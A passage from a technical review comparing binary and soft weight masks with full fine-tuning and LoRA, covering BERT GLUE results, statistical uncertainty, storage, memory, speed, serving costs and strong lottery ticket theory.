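Radiya-Dixit and Wang tested only BERT-base, on eight GLUE tasks. The table above leaves out three of them: MNLI, QQP and STS-B. In QQP, the model judges whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing, and in STS-B it rates how similar two sentences are. They trained the head freely and started with masks that kept almost all the pretrained weights.

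| Task | Fine-tuned | Masked | Difference | Weights set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 67.1 | 68.8 | +1.7 | 1.0% |
| MRPC | 90.7 | 91.3 | +0.6 | 1.3% |
| STS-B | 88.5 | 88.2 | −0.3 | 2.2% |
| CoLA | 55.2 | 50.8 | −4.4 | 2.9% |
| SST-2 | 92.7 | 91.3 | −1.4 | 7.4% |
| QNLI | 91.6 | 89.8 | −1.8 | 10.3% |
| QQP | 88.5 | 87.2 | −1.3 | 12.6% |
| MNLI | 84.3 | 81.5 | −2.8 | 12.9% |

Scores are F1 for MRPC and QQP, correlations for CoLA and STS-B, and accuracy for the others. Radiya-Dixit and Wang say the masks learn every task "without noticeable degradation". That description fits the three smallest datasets but understates the loss on the other five. On MNLI, a drop of 2.8 points means about 275 more mistakes on the 9,815 sentence pairs in the development set.

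The MNLI gap is too large to be explained by a lucky fine-tuning run. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT on MNLI that differed only in their random seeds. The copies' accuracy on the development set ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%, so even the worst scored about two points higher than the masked model.

The wins on RTE and MRPC are less certain. Each masked score comes from a single training run, and the published margins of error cover only variation from randomly drawing the mask after training, not variation between training runs. The MRPC comparison also depends on which baseline is used, since fine-tuning scored 90.7 in the run shown in the table but averaged 89.4 over ten runs.

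In another experiment in the same paper, Radiya-Dixit and Wang masked a limited set of layers, leaving out the key matrices, the last two blocks and the word embeddings, and repeated the MRPC training ten times. With 30% of the covered weights set to zero, the average F1 was 87.4 with a standard deviation of 2.2, compared with 0.7 for ten fine-tuning runs. Those masks were much sparser than the one that scored 91.3, so that mask's scores may not vary by the same amount. But if their standard deviation is anywhere near 2.2, a single result 0.6 points above the baseline is weak evidence about which method is better.

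### Why the two papers disagree about BERT

The two papers share five tasks, and their results differ most clearly on CoLA. Zhao and colleagues measured a loss of 0.1 points from masking compared with fine-tuning, while Radiya-Dixit and Wang measured a loss of 4.4. On QNLI, Zhao and colleagues measured a gain of 0.3 points, and Radiya-Dixit and Wang a loss of 1.8.

The heads cannot account for this, because Radiya-Dixit and Wang gave their masked models a trained head, which should have been an advantage over a head of masked random weights. The choice of which layers to mask also explains little. Zhao and colleagues left BERT's two lowest blocks unmasked, but when they masked all twelve, the CoLA score fell only from 59.5 to 59.2.

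Training time more plausibly explains the difference between the two papers' masking results. The step counts that Radiya-Dixit and Wang report correspond to three passes through each dataset, while Zhao and colleagues allowed up to ten. Longer training appears to have helped fine-tuning too, since Zhao and colleagues' fine-tuned model scored 59.6 on CoLA, against 55.2 for Radiya-Dixit and Wang's. But the masked models' scores differ by about twice as much, 59.5 against 50.8. Masks may need more training because each weight's mask score has to change by some amount before the weight is switched off.

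Learning-rate tuning could matter as much. Zhao and colleagues searched for the best learning rate on every task, while Radiya-Dixit and Wang trained all their masks at one rate. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) gives an idea of the possible effect by comparing LoRA with full fine-tuning on an encoder (a model that, like BERT, turns text into vectors rather than generating text) that classifies prompts by safety. Switching both methods to learning rates chosen on validation data raised LoRA's accuracy by 1.88 points and lowered full fine-tuning's by 0.56. A change of that size would close most of the gaps that Radiya-Dixit and Wang found, but not those on MNLI and CoLA.

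Their masks also stayed random after training, so each draw removed some weights that the mask was supposed to keep, while Zhao and colleagues' trained masks are fixed. On MNLI, the scores of ten draws had a standard deviation of only 0.1, so all ten were about equally accurate. A fixed mask might still have been more accurate than any of them.

Neither team changed these features one at a time, so the cause remains uncertain. A later experiment suggests that the losses on MNLI and QQP are avoidable. In *A Win-win Deal*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2022) trained fixed, thresholded masks on pretrained BERT for MNLI, QQP and FEVER, a fact-checking task, and averaged four runs. Subnetworks with less than 50% of their weights removed were "competitive" with a fine-tuned BERT. The masks were trained for five passes through MNLI and seven through QQP, compared with three for fine-tuning. The paper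 shows these results as curves and doesn't say how close a score must be to count as "competitive", so this is weaker evidence than a table of scores would be.

Above that level, training the weights starts to help. Liu and colleagues found that with 70% of the weights removed, a mask trained on MNLI improved more slowly and reached lower accuracy over pretrained weights than over weights that had already been fine-tuned. With masking, Radiya-Dixit and Wang saw little loss in performance up to 40% sparsity. Training the weights while gradually removing the smallest ones raised that limit to 50%, and also did better than masking at higher sparsities.

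Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran the newest test of masking, on generative models, in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Deleting Weights in LLM Post-Training*. They found that masks did worse than full fine-tuning on small models but matched it on the largest ones they tried.

### What a few hundred examples can show

The RTE development set has 277 sentence pairs, so each pair accounts for 0.36 percentage points of accuracy. MRPC has 408 pairs, SST-2 has 872 sentences and CoLA has 1,042. An accuracy of 69% on RTE has a standard error of 2.8 points from the choice of examples alone. Comparing two models on the same pairs removes part of this error, because a pair that is hard for one model is often hard for the other.

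On RTE with BERT, the standard deviation across random seeds was 2.7 points for fine-tuning and 3.0 for masking. With four runs of each, the difference between the averages has a standard error of about 2.0 points, so masking's lead of 0.3 points is compatible with a true difference of nearly five points in either direction. This is no reason to think masking is worse on RTE, but it isn't enough to show that the two methods are equally good.

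Showing that two methods perform equally well takes a different kind of test. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* counts two methods as equivalent only if the whole 90% confidence interval for their difference lies within two percentage points of zero. With 15 seeds per method, the first comparison was inconclusive. After the change of learning rates, LoRA scored 84.45% and fine-tuning 84.07%. The interval ran from 0 to 0.75 points in LoRA's favour, so the two counted as equivalent. The standard deviation of LoRA's scores also fell from 1.99 to 0.65.

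Zhao and colleagues published averages and standard deviations that allow a rough version of the same calculation for masked BERT. A positive number means masking did better.

| Task | Difference | Approximate 90% interval | Within two points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | −0.1 | −0.6 to +0.4 | Yes |
| QNLI | +0.3 | −0.4 to +1.0 | Yes |
| MRPC | +0.7 | −0.6 to +2.0 | Borderline |
| RTE | +0.3 | −3.6 to +4.2 | No |

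These intervals cover variation between seeds but not the uncertainty from testing on a limited number of sentences, so the true uncertainty is larger. CoLA is missing because the paper gives two standard deviations for the same masked result, 0.1 in the main comparison and 1.0 in an appendix.

The BERT results for MRPC, RTE and CoLA are also slightly biased towards masking. Zhao and colleagues chose which blocks to mask and the initial sparsity using the same development sets on which they reported scores. For fine-tuning, they tuned only the learning rate. Masking all twelve blocks lowered RTE accuracy from 69.5 to 67.3, which would have put masking about two points behind fine-tuning instead of just ahead.

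### How much of the score comes from the mask

A mask should be credited only with gains that a simpler method could not have achieved. Radiya-Dixit and Wang ran two controls on MRPC, one with a trained head on an unchanged BERT and one with a mask over shuffled weights. Both had an F1 of 81.2, no better than answering "paraphrase" every time. Taken at face value, these results mean that training the head alone did not help and that the mask needed pretrained weights to be useful.

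However, a model that gives the same answer every time may just have been trained badly. In *The hidden advantage of mask resampling* (2026), which is about masking words in BERT's pretraining, not masking weights, a smaller BERT at first always predicted the most common class on MRPC, CoLA and RTE after full fine-tuning. Trying other learning rates fixed this.

Something similar may have limited the head in Radiya-Dixit and Wang's control. At their usual learning rate for weights, Adam's limit on step size would have let each of the head's weights move by at most about 0.007 during MRPC training. That may be enough to shift every answer towards the more common class but too little to learn which sentence pairs differ.

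Other frozen encoders do much better with only a trained head. *Separating Representation from Reconstruction Enables Scalable Text Encoders* (2026) reports a Matthews correlation of 48.7 on CoLA, where guessing would give 0, for CrossBERT, a newer encoder with 279 million parameters. *Fine-Tuning Without Gradients?* (2026) reports 87.9% accuracy on SST-2 and 91.1% on AG News when only the head is trained, compared with 94.2% and 92.9% for full fine-tuning of the same encoder. These models differ from BERT-base, so their scores can't be compared directly with the masking results.

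They do suggest that some tasks are a harder test of a mask than others. On AG News, the head alone came within two points of fine-tuning, which leaves little room for further adaptation to help. The gap on SST-2 was more than six points. Zhao and colleagues do not report head-only scores, so it is unclear how much their masks improved on pretrained BERT with only a trained head. A near tie with fine-tuning on AG News is probably weaker evidence for masking than one on SST-2 or CoLA.

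Zhao and colleagues used t-SNE, a method for drawing high-dimensional data in two dimensions, to plot the vectors that the last block produces for the SST-2 development sentences. Positive and negative sentences were mixed together in the pretrained models but formed almost separate groups in both the fine-tuned and the masked models. Deleting weights had therefore rearranged the sentence vectors by sentiment. A head might still work on the pretrained models' vectors, though, since a direction that separates the classes among 768 dimensions can easily disappear in a two-dimensional plot.

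The shuffled-weights control has the same weakness as the head-only one. Radiya-Dixit and Wang conclude that good masks exist only for pretrained weights, but they show only that a procedure that worked on pretrained weights failed on shuffled ones, and they give a figure only for MRPC. A different learning rate, more training or a sparser starting mask might have found a good mask. The ten-point difference is still strong evidence that pretraining makes a good mask much easier to find.

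### Are the 1% masks really that small?

Radiya-Dixit and Wang report that BERT can learn a task when a mask removes only 1% of its weights. Part of that 1% may be noise, because random sampling switches off about 0.67% of the weights at the start of training, when every score is 5. The paper describes this starting point as 0% sparsity. If the final zeros were counted in sampled masks, chance could account for about two thirds of the 1.0% on RTE and half of the zeros on MRPC.

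This would make the claim more surprising in one way, since even fewer of the deletions would be useful. The masks would also be less consistent than the percentages suggest. Only a minority of the deletions would be learned, and the rest would happen by chance, changing with every draw and having little effect on the score.

Radiya-Dixit and Wang found that their masks did not simply delete the smallest weights, a result that also needs to be compared with chance. On MNLI, the deleted weights had an average magnitude of 0.032, compared with 0.0033 for the same number of the smallest weights. The largest weight the QQP mask deleted had a magnitude of 6.4, whereas pruning the smallest weights to the same sparsity would have deleted nothing above 0.0093.

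The comparison rules out pruning by size. It does not show that large weights were more likely to be deleted, because random deletion would also remove many weights that are far from the smallest. Across the eight tasks, the average magnitude of the deleted weights stays between 0.032 and 0.038, while the share of weights deleted ranges from 1.0% to 12.9%. We would expect this if size played little part in the selection. It also fits how Adam trains the scores, because its updates are largely independent of the size of the weights.

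Something other than size must then distinguish the useful deletions. During training on MNLI, accuracy rose roughly in line with the number of zeros in the mask. The head was training at the same time, so this alone doesn't prove that the deletions caused the improvement. But the MRPC control suggests that the head could achieve nothing by itself. If so, most of the improvement must have come from the mask.

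### How masked models do on other datasets

Two models can earn the same score even if one has learned to recognise sentiment and the other relies on quirks of the training set, such as a word that happens to appear mostly in positive reviews. Zhao and colleagues checked for this by training BERT on one sentiment dataset and testing it on another.

| Trained on | Tested on | Always the most common answer | Fine-tuned | Masked |
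|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets (SEM) | Film reviews (SST-2) | 50.9 | 69.8 | 70.9 |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | Tweets (SEM) | 74.4 | 64.3 | 61.0 |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | Film reviews (IMDB) | 50.0 | 85.25 | 84.79 |

Models trained on tweets did fairly well on film reviews. When models were trained on film reviews and tested on tweets, both methods did worse than always giving the most common answer, and masking scored 3.3 points lower than fine-tuning. Zhao and colleagues suspected that the models had learned nothing from the film sentences about emojis and other signs of feeling on Twitter. They therefore tried IMDB, another collection of film reviews, where both methods did well and fine-tuning was ahead by half a point.

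They conclude that masking and fine-tuning generalise about equally well, and their results support this for sentiment. But the tests would not reveal much about how each model reaches its answers. McCoy and colleagues tested 100 fine-tuned copies of BERT on sentence pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first does not imply the second. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66.2%, even though the models were within 1.2 points of one another on the MNLI development set. Since fine-tuned models with similar average scores can differ this much, similar scores can't establish that a masked model and a fine-tuned one have learned the same thing.

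### The straight path between a masked and a fine-tuned model

Zhao and colleagues also compared the models' weights directly. All the weights of a network can be treated as the coordinates of a single point, so two trained networks are two points, and a straight line runs between them. If W₀ is the fine-tuned model and W₁ the masked one, the models on that line are

W(γ) = W₀ + γ(W₁ − W₀), with γ between 0 and 1

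Suppose a weight starts at 0.80, fine-tuning moves it to 0.81, and the mask keeps it at 0.80. Halfway along the line between the fine-tuned and masked models, it is 0.805. Suppose another weight starts at −0.50, fine-tuning moves it to −0.49, and the mask sets it to 0. At the halfway point, it is −0.245. The halfway model therefore has about half of the changes fine-tuning made to the weights the mask keeps, and the weights the mask deletes have shrunk by about half.

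Such a mixture may not work, because a straight line between two sets of weights with low loss can pass through weights where the model performs badly. Zhao and colleagues tested the line on MRPC and SST-2, using their best BERT and RoBERTa models, and development accuracy stayed nearly constant along it. Accuracy did change along the line from the pretrained model to either adapted one, so the first result isn't just due to BERT tolerating any change of weights. They also trained a curved path with three adjustable points between the ends, and the result on MRPC was similar.

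A flat path would make sense if the two sets of changes were small enough that the model's outputs changed roughly in proportion to them. The halfway model's outputs would then be close to the average of the two models' outputs, which would favour the right answer wherever both models do.

Accuracy does not drop much along the path between the masked and fine-tuned solutions, even though fine-tuning moves all the weights a little and masking sets some of them to zero. Zhao and colleagues read this as confirmation that masking is effective, since it finds solutions in the same connected region of low loss as fine-tuning. The development scores are better evidence of effectiveness, because a path between two poor models could be flat too.

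Loss does not always stay low along a straight line between the weights of two fine-tuned models. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) measured loss along such lines between pairs of fine-tuned BERT models, including some of the MNLI models that McCoy and colleagues had trained. All the models started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the initial head and the order of the training examples. On MNLI, QQP and CoLA, loss rose sharply along some of the lines. The models fell into clusters, and loss stayed low between models in the same cluster but rose between models in different clusters.

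The clusters also differed in how their models solved the task. On MNLI, models in one cluster tended to treat a sentence as an unordered bag of words, while those in another used sentence structure, though sometimes through faulty shortcuts. A path between a masked and a fine-tuned model could therefore be a sign that they handle unfamiliar sentences similarly.

The evidence from Zhao and colleagues is too limited to support that conclusion. They tested MRPC and SST-2, for which Juneja and colleagues report no clusters. They also compared a masked and a fine-tuned model trained with the same seed, which removes much of the randomness that separated the fine-tuned models in the later study. They measured accuracy, which can stay level while the loss rises because the model assigns lower probability to its correct answers. However, the ridges that Juneja and colleagues found on MNLI were high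 enough to lower accuracy as well. A stronger test would interpolate linearly between one masked MNLI model and many fine-tuned ones with different seeds, then check whether the masked model behaves like the cluster it connects to best.

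## What does a mask save, and what does it cost?

A mask saves storage when several tasks share one pretrained model, but little else. Training a mask over most of a model takes nearly as much memory as full fine-tuning, and the masked model usually runs no faster. LoRA usually takes less storage than a mask, but it came out a year after the two 2020 BERT papers, so neither includes that comparison.

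### Storing many versions of BERT

BERT-base has about 109.5 million parameters. At 32 bits, or 4 bytes, each, one copy takes 438 MB.

Zhao and colleagues trained masks for the six matrices in ten of the twelve blocks, plus the head and the pooler, a 768-by-768 layer just below the head. These masks have 71.4 million entries, which take 8.9 MB at one bit each, about 2% of a full copy of the model. A rank-8 LoRA on the query and value matrices takes 1.2 MB at 32 bits per number. Each of the 24 matrices needs 2 × 768 × 8 = 12,288 trained numbers, or about 295,000 in all.

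| Tasks | Fine-tuned copies | One copy plus masks | One copy plus LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 438 MB | 447 MB | 439 MB |
| 4 | 1,752 MB | 474 MB | 443 MB |
| 11 | 4,818 MB | 536 MB | 451 MB |
| 100 | 43,800 MB | 1,330 MB | 556 MB |

For a single task, masking takes more storage than fine-tuning. From the second task on, it takes much less, but each mask is still more than seven times the size of the LoRA.

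Zhao and colleagues also used the storage saving to build ensembles, which combine the predictions of several models trained on the same task. An ensemble of four masked models had a lower test error than a single fine-tuned model on all five tasks they tested, and took only 36 MB more storage. It needs more computing time, though, because the model has to run four times.

Much of LoRA's storage advantage comes from adapting only two matrices per block. On one n-by-n matrix, a mask takes n² bits, while a LoRA of rank r with b-bit numbers takes 2nrb bits. The mask is smaller when r is greater than n/(2b). For BERT's 768-by-768 matrices at 32 bits, the two take the same space at rank 12.

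A mask gets larger relative to a LoRA as models grow, because the number of weights in a matrix rises with the square of its width, while the size of a LoRA rises only in proportion to the width. A mask over 7 billion weights takes 875 MB. Llama 2 7B has 32 blocks and vectors of 4,096 numbers, so a rank-8 LoRA on its query and value matrices has 4.2 million parameters and takes 17 MB at 32 bits, about a fiftieth of the mask. Large models also tend to use 16-bit weights, so a mask is one sixteenth the size of the weights it covers instead of one thirty-second.

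### Compressing the mask

One bit per weight is wasteful when nearly all the entries are the same. A mask with d entries, z of them zero, is one of "d choose z" possible masks, so numbering them all takes log₂ of that count in bits. Zhang and colleagues use the standard approximation, which is d × H(p), where p = z/d is the sparsity and

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

An entropy coder, a program that gives common patterns short codes, can get close to this size. The formula is symmetrical, so a mask that removes 99% of the weights compresses as well as one that removes 1%. A mask that removes 50% is the worst case, because it can't be compressed unless the zeros follow some pattern.

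| Sparsity | Bits per weight | BERT mask | Mask for 7 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.006 | 0.06 MB | 5.4 MB |
| 1% | 0.081 | 0.7 MB | 71 MB |
| 5% | 0.286 | 2.6 MB | 251 MB |
| 13% | 0.557 | 5.0 MB | 488 MB |
| 50% | 1 | 8.9 MB | 875 MB |

The masks that Radiya-Dixit and Wang trained on BERT had between 1% and 89% zeros, depending on the starting mask. Masks that initially kept almost every weight ended with between 1.0% zeros (on RTE) and 12.9% (on MNLI). With 1% zeros, the compressed BERT mask is smaller than the 1.2 MB LoRA, and the two are the same size at about 1.8%. Stored at 16 bits, the LoRA would take 0.6 MB, slightly less than the mask with 1% zeros.

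Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Fine-Tuning*, applied masks to vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They say that binary masks take substantially less storage than separate adapters, which are small added modules such as LoRA. Whether that is true depends on the share of zeros in the mask, which ranged from 0.05% to 3% in their best binary masks, depending on the model. For a model with 7 billion weights, a compressed mask with 0.05% zeros would be smaller than the rank-8 LoRA, but one with 3% zeros would take 170 MB, ten times as much as the LoRA. Without compression, either mask would be far larger than the LoRA.

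Their main results also come from soft masks, and this arithmetic doesn't apply to those. A soft mask stores a number for each weight instead of a bit, so at 16 bits it takes as much space as a 16-bit fine-tuned copy of the same weights.

Masks do not save storage across tasks if each one starts from a different fine-tuned model. Most of Zhang and colleagues' experiments on Llama and Qwen use a different model for each mask, but in some, the masks for mathematics, coding and instruction-following all start from a single checkpoint trained on all three.

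A mask barely shrinks a model stored on its own. Zhang and colleagues calculate the saving for 8-bit weights with 2.7% removed. Leaving out those weights saves 0.216 bits per original weight, but recording which ones are missing takes 0.179 bits. The net saving is 0.037 bits out of 8, or less than half a percent. At 1% sparsity, the record takes up slightly more space than leaving out the weights saves.

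### Memory during training

The mask is reduced to one bit per weight only after training. During training, each masked weight has a real-valued score, and the optimiser stores additional values for each score.

With Adam and 32-bit numbers, full fine-tuning stores 16 bytes per weight: 4 each for the weight, its gradient and Adam's two running averages. A masked weight needs 20 bytes, because the frozen weight stays in memory alongside its score, the score's gradient and the two averages. A frozen weight without a mask needs only 4. If a mask covers a fraction f of the model's weights, the average is 4 + 16f bytes per weight, so masking uses less memory than full fine-tuning only when f is below three quarters.

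The masks of Zhao and colleagues cover 65% of BERT-base. By this count, training one takes 1.58 GB, compared with 1.75 GB for full fine-tuning and 0.44 GB for the rank-8 LoRA. These figures leave out activations, the intermediate results that training keeps to calculate gradients, and the masked copies of the weights that the software may create at each step. Those copies could cancel the saving over fine-tuning.

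*Rethinking Fine-Tuning* reports the peak memory for a vision-language model built on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with about half a billion weights.

| What training adjusts | Share of parameters | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|
| All the weights | 100% | 61.2 GB |
| Mask scores, attention and feed-forward | 73% | 55.1 GB |
| Mask scores, attention only | 9% | 38.1 GB |

Masking both parts of each block saved 10% of memory, and masking attention alone saved 38%. At 16 bytes per weight, half a billion weights take up only about 8 GB, so most of the 61.2 GB must be something else, probably activations. This would also help explain why masking attention alone saves so much. The gradient of a score depends on the input to its layer, so training has to store that input for every masked layer, but it can discard the input to a frozen linear layer that has no mask.

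These measurements are for soft masks. Binary masks need just as many scores, so their training memory is probably similar.

Diff Pruning, a related form of sparse fine-tuning, has the same problem. It learns which weights to update while it trains them. *Training Neural Networks with Fixed Sparse Masks* (2021) notes that storing and updating the mask significantly increases the memory needed during training. Choosing the weights once, before training starts, avoids this extra memory use, but then the method no longer learns the mask by gradient descent.

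### Training time

*Rethinking Fine-Tuning* also reports how many hours each method took to reach stable, optimal validation performance. Dividing those hours by the share of the training data used gives the hours per full pass. Each cell below lists hours to convergence, then hours per full pass. The masks cover both attention and feed-forward layers.

| Language model | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Soft mask |
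|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 4.9 / 5.5 | 3.1 / 4.8 | 3.8 / 5.7 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 5.8 / 6.2 | 4.5 / 5.9 | 4.3 / 5.8 |
| Gemma-2B | 14.0 / 15.9 | 9.4 / 14.7 | 8.2 / 14.1 |
| Phi-2-2.7B | 13.5 / 15.7 | 8.2 / 12.2 | 8.1 / 12.7 |

Masking reached its best performance sooner than full fine-tuning on all four models. Most of the time saved came from needing less data, since a full pass took from 19% less to 4% more time than with fine-tuning. Masking and LoRA took similar time per pass. The times to convergence exclude the search for a good starting score and temperature, which the team ran for each model on a tenth of the data.

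Masking a model after full fine-tuning requires additional training. Zhang and colleagues describe the extra training on Llama and Qwen as very little, but for Llama 2, the best masked mathematics model needed 983 million training tokens in total, 67% more than the 590 million for the best fine-tuned model. For coding and instruction-following, the increase was about 33%. These figures exclude the trial runs for choosing which layers to mask.

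### Why the masked model runs no faster

After training, software can multiply the mask into the weights and save the result as an ordinary matrix. Running the masked model then takes as much computation as running the original, because processors multiply dense matrices in large regular blocks, and multiplying by zero takes as long as multiplying by any other number.

Skipping the zeros requires a sparse format that records where the remaining weights are. If each 32-bit weight is stored with a 16-bit position, the matrix shrinks only when more than a third of the weights are removed. The scattered positions also slow memory access. Even if skipping zeros added no overhead, removing 5% of the multiplications would make a layer only 1.05 times as fast, and removing 13% would make it 1.15 times as fast.

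Radiya-Dixit and Wang said that sparse operations could save computation, and Wang later added that this would need proper hardware acceleration. Zhao and colleagues said that their masks have too few zeros to speed up inference.

Removing whole rows and columns avoids the problem, because what remains is a smaller dense matrix that any processor can multiply quickly. Svirsky, Refael and Lindenbaum (2024), in *FineGates*, trained one gate for each row and each column of the frozen matrices in RoBERTa. The layer becomes

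y = [ω_r · W · ω_c]x

where ω_r and ω_c are vectors of gates, and a gate of 0 removes its entire row or column. Training the gates works much like the hard concrete method, but with normally distributed noise.

A 768-by-768 matrix then needs 1,536 gates instead of 589,824 mask entries. RoBERTa-base needs about 166,000 gates, roughly half the number of trained parameters in the rank-8 LoRA that Svirsky and colleagues compared against. If the gates end up at exactly 0 or 1, they take only 21 kB of storage per task. Gates therefore need much less training memory and storage than a mask over individual weights.

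Svirsky and colleagues removed 25 million of RoBERTa-base's 125 million parameters, and the smaller model scored within 2.5 points of full fine-tuning on eight GLUE tasks, with at most 10,000 training examples each. Removing columns from a weight matrix reduces the number of multiplications proportionally, so removing 20% of the columns could make the matrix multiplication at most 1.25 times as fast. The researchers measured shorter running times on a CPU and a GPU, although selecting the remaining columns adds a small overhead.

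A gate over a whole attention head or neuron cannot remove a harmful weight without also removing the useful weights in the same row or column. On the Qwen2.5-0.5B vision-language model, masks over whole heads and neurons scored lower than masks over single weights on all four tests, though the team had not tuned the settings for the head and neuron masks.

### Serving many tasks from one copy

The figures in the storage table apply only if all tasks share one copy of the weights. Merging a mask into the weights produces a separate full-size model, so a server that keeps a merged model in memory for every task loses the saving. It could instead merge each mask only when a request for that task arrives, but merging overwrites the masked weights with zeros, so the server would also need an untouched copy to restore them for the next task. With LoRA, the server can recover the original weights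 by subtracting the added matrix, apart from small rounding errors.

Another option is to leave the weights alone and correct the output. If M̄ has a 1 wherever the mask M has a 0, then

(W ⊙ M)x = Wx − (W ⊙ M̄)x

In the four-weight layer from the first section, the unmasked outputs for the input (1, 2) were −0.2 and 2.7. The mask deletes the weight −0.5, which had contributed −1.0 to the first output. Subtracting −1.0 from −0.2 gives 0.8, the same result as applying the mask directly.

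The first term, Wx, uses the same weights for every task, so a server can process requests for different tasks in one batch and then apply each task's correction. For a 768-by-768 matrix and a mask with 5% zeros, the correction takes about 29,500 multiplications per token, using weights scattered through the matrix. A rank-8 LoRA takes 12,288, all in small dense matrices, which suit the hardware better.

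*PetS* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2022) describes a server that shares one frozen model among many tasks in this way. The server could handle up to 25 times as many tasks at once, and it increased throughput by 1.53 times on desktop graphics cards and 1.63 times on server cards. It also supports adapters and other methods, so these figures do not measure the gain from masks alone.

Tasks that share weights may still need separate computation to process the same sentence. *A Flexible Multi-Task Model for BERT Serving* (2021) points out that adapters change the data flowing through the model, so each task needs a separate full pass. Masks also change the data, from the first masked block onwards. If BERT's two lowest blocks are unmasked, four tasks can share those two but must run the other ten separately, for 42 block computations instead of 48. Masking only the top four blocks would cut this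 to 24 and make each mask less than half the size. How much performance drops would depend on the task. CoLA, for example, benefits from masking more blocks.

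## What can switching weights off change, and what can it never change?

A mask can only keep a weight or set it to zero, so it can never enlarge a weight or reverse its sign. Removing weights can still change a great deal about what a network computes, because every output is a sum over many weights. A wide enough network with random weights can be masked to closely approximate any smaller network. BERT is too narrow for that guarantee to apply, so only experiments can show how much masking can change what it computes.

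### The corners of a box

A mask changes a weight w by either 0 or −w. Take a neuron, meaning one output of a layer, with the weights 0.5 and −0.2. It has four masked versions:

(0.5, −0.2), (0.5, 0), (0, −0.2), (0, 0)

With two weights, the models a binary mask can produce are the corners of a rectangle, with zero at one corner and the pretrained weights at the opposite one. With N weights, they are the 2ᴺ corners of an N-dimensional box. A soft mask can also reach points inside the box, but nothing outside it. Zhang and colleagues write the limits on a change Δ to a weight w as Δ · w ≤ 0 and |Δ| ≤ |w|, and use them to derive a generalisation bound.

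Suppose a neuron's frozen weights are (0.5, −0.2) and a task needs (0.5, 0.2). The closest a mask can get is (0.5, 0), which ignores the second input. For the input (1, 1), the neuron should output 0.7, but the best mask gives 0.5. Full fine-tuning or LoRA could add 0.4 to the second weight.

Masking also can't change small weights by much. A weight of 0.001 can change by at most 0.001, so if pretraining left two units almost unconnected, a mask can't connect them.

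Mallya and colleagues let each mask entry in their image networks be −1, 0 or 1, so that a mask could also reverse a weight's sign. The results were not significantly different from those of binary masks. Being unable to reverse signs therefore seems to have made little difference to performance on those tasks.

### How deleting weights can flip a sign

One reason is that an input usually reaches an output by many routes. In the next example, a single input x reaches the output through four hidden units. Each unit applies ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero.

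| Hidden unit | Weight from the input | Weight to the output | Mask on the output weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 3 | −1 | −0.2 | 1 |
| 4 | −1 | 0.4 | 0 |

Before masking, an input of 1 activates the first two units, and the output is 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2. An input of −1 activates the other two, and the output is −0.2 + 0.4 = 0.2. The network therefore computes −0.2x. With units 2 and 4 switched off, it computes 0.2x. Masking has flipped the sign of the output, although every remaining weight has kept its own. If the second input of the earlier neuron passed through these four units, masking could produce the target (0.5, 0.2).

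Deletion can also strengthen an effect. Switching off units 1 and 3 instead gives −0.4x, twice the original output. Both the reversal and the increase depend on routes through the network that partly cancel each other. If every route from an input pushed the output in the same direction, a mask could weaken the effect but never reverse or strengthen it.

### Why choosing weights can replace training them

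Ramanujan and colleagues conjectured that a large enough random network already contains a subnetwork as accurate as a trained network, an idea known as the strong lottery ticket hypothesis. *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Malach, Yehudai and colleagues, 2020) gave the first proof, for fully connected ReLU networks.

Their theorem covers any target network with l layers and weights of limited size. For any error ε and failure probability δ, a wide enough random network with 2l layers contains, with probability at least 1 − δ, a subnetwork whose output stays within ε of the target's for every input vector of length at most 1. The subnetwork needs only a constant factor more weights than the target.

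The doubled depth provides the extra routes. A layer has exactly one weight between each input and each output, so a mask over a random layer of the same shape can only keep or delete that one random number. Adding a hidden layer creates one route per hidden unit between each input and output, and each route contributes the product of its two random weights. Malach and colleagues look for single routes whose product is close to the target weight. They need one route for positive inputs and another for negative ones, since a = ReLU(a) − ReLU(−a) for any number a.

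Matching each weight with a single random number requires a wide network, because getting within 0.01 of a target takes on the order of 100 candidates. *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum* (Pensia, Nagle and colleagues, 2020) sharply reduced that number by matching each weight with a sum of several candidates.

Suppose the target weight is 0.37 and the six candidates are 0.52, −0.31, 0.18, −0.74, 0.09 and 0.66. The closest single candidate, 0.52, is off by 0.15. But six candidates have 2⁶ = 64 subsets, and two of these come much closer:

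0.66 − 0.31 = 0.35

0.52 − 0.31 + 0.18 = 0.39

Both are within 0.02 of the target. Each added candidate doubles the number of subsets, so a seventh would bring it to 128. The number of candidates needed therefore grows in proportion to log(1/ε) instead of 1/ε. Pensia and colleagues took this result from earlier mathematical work on random subset sums.

For a target network of width d and depth l, they proved that a random network of depth 2l and width proportional to d log(dl/min(ε, δ)) is enough. The same random network works for every target of that shape, with a different mask for each.

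They also tried the idea on a network that recognised handwritten digits with 97.19% accuracy. They replaced each of its 397,000 trained weights with a subset of random numbers, drawing on 3.7 million random numbers, or about nine per weight. Accuracy stayed at 97.19%. Finding the subsets took 21.5 hours on 36 processor cores. The solver needed the trained weights as targets, whereas mask training has to find a solution from examples.

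Experiments with trained masks also show that width helps. Ramanujan and colleagues masked the narrower ResNet-50 as well as the random Wide ResNet-50 from the first section. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet.

| Network | Total weights | Trained weights | Mask on random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 25 million | 76.1% | 68.6% |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 69 million | 78.1% | 73.3% |

The gap fell from 7.5 points to 4.8 in the wider network. On the easier CIFAR-10 images, it disappeared once a six-layer convolutional network was wide enough. Wider networks did better even with the same number of weights kept, so the benefit came partly from having more weights to choose from.

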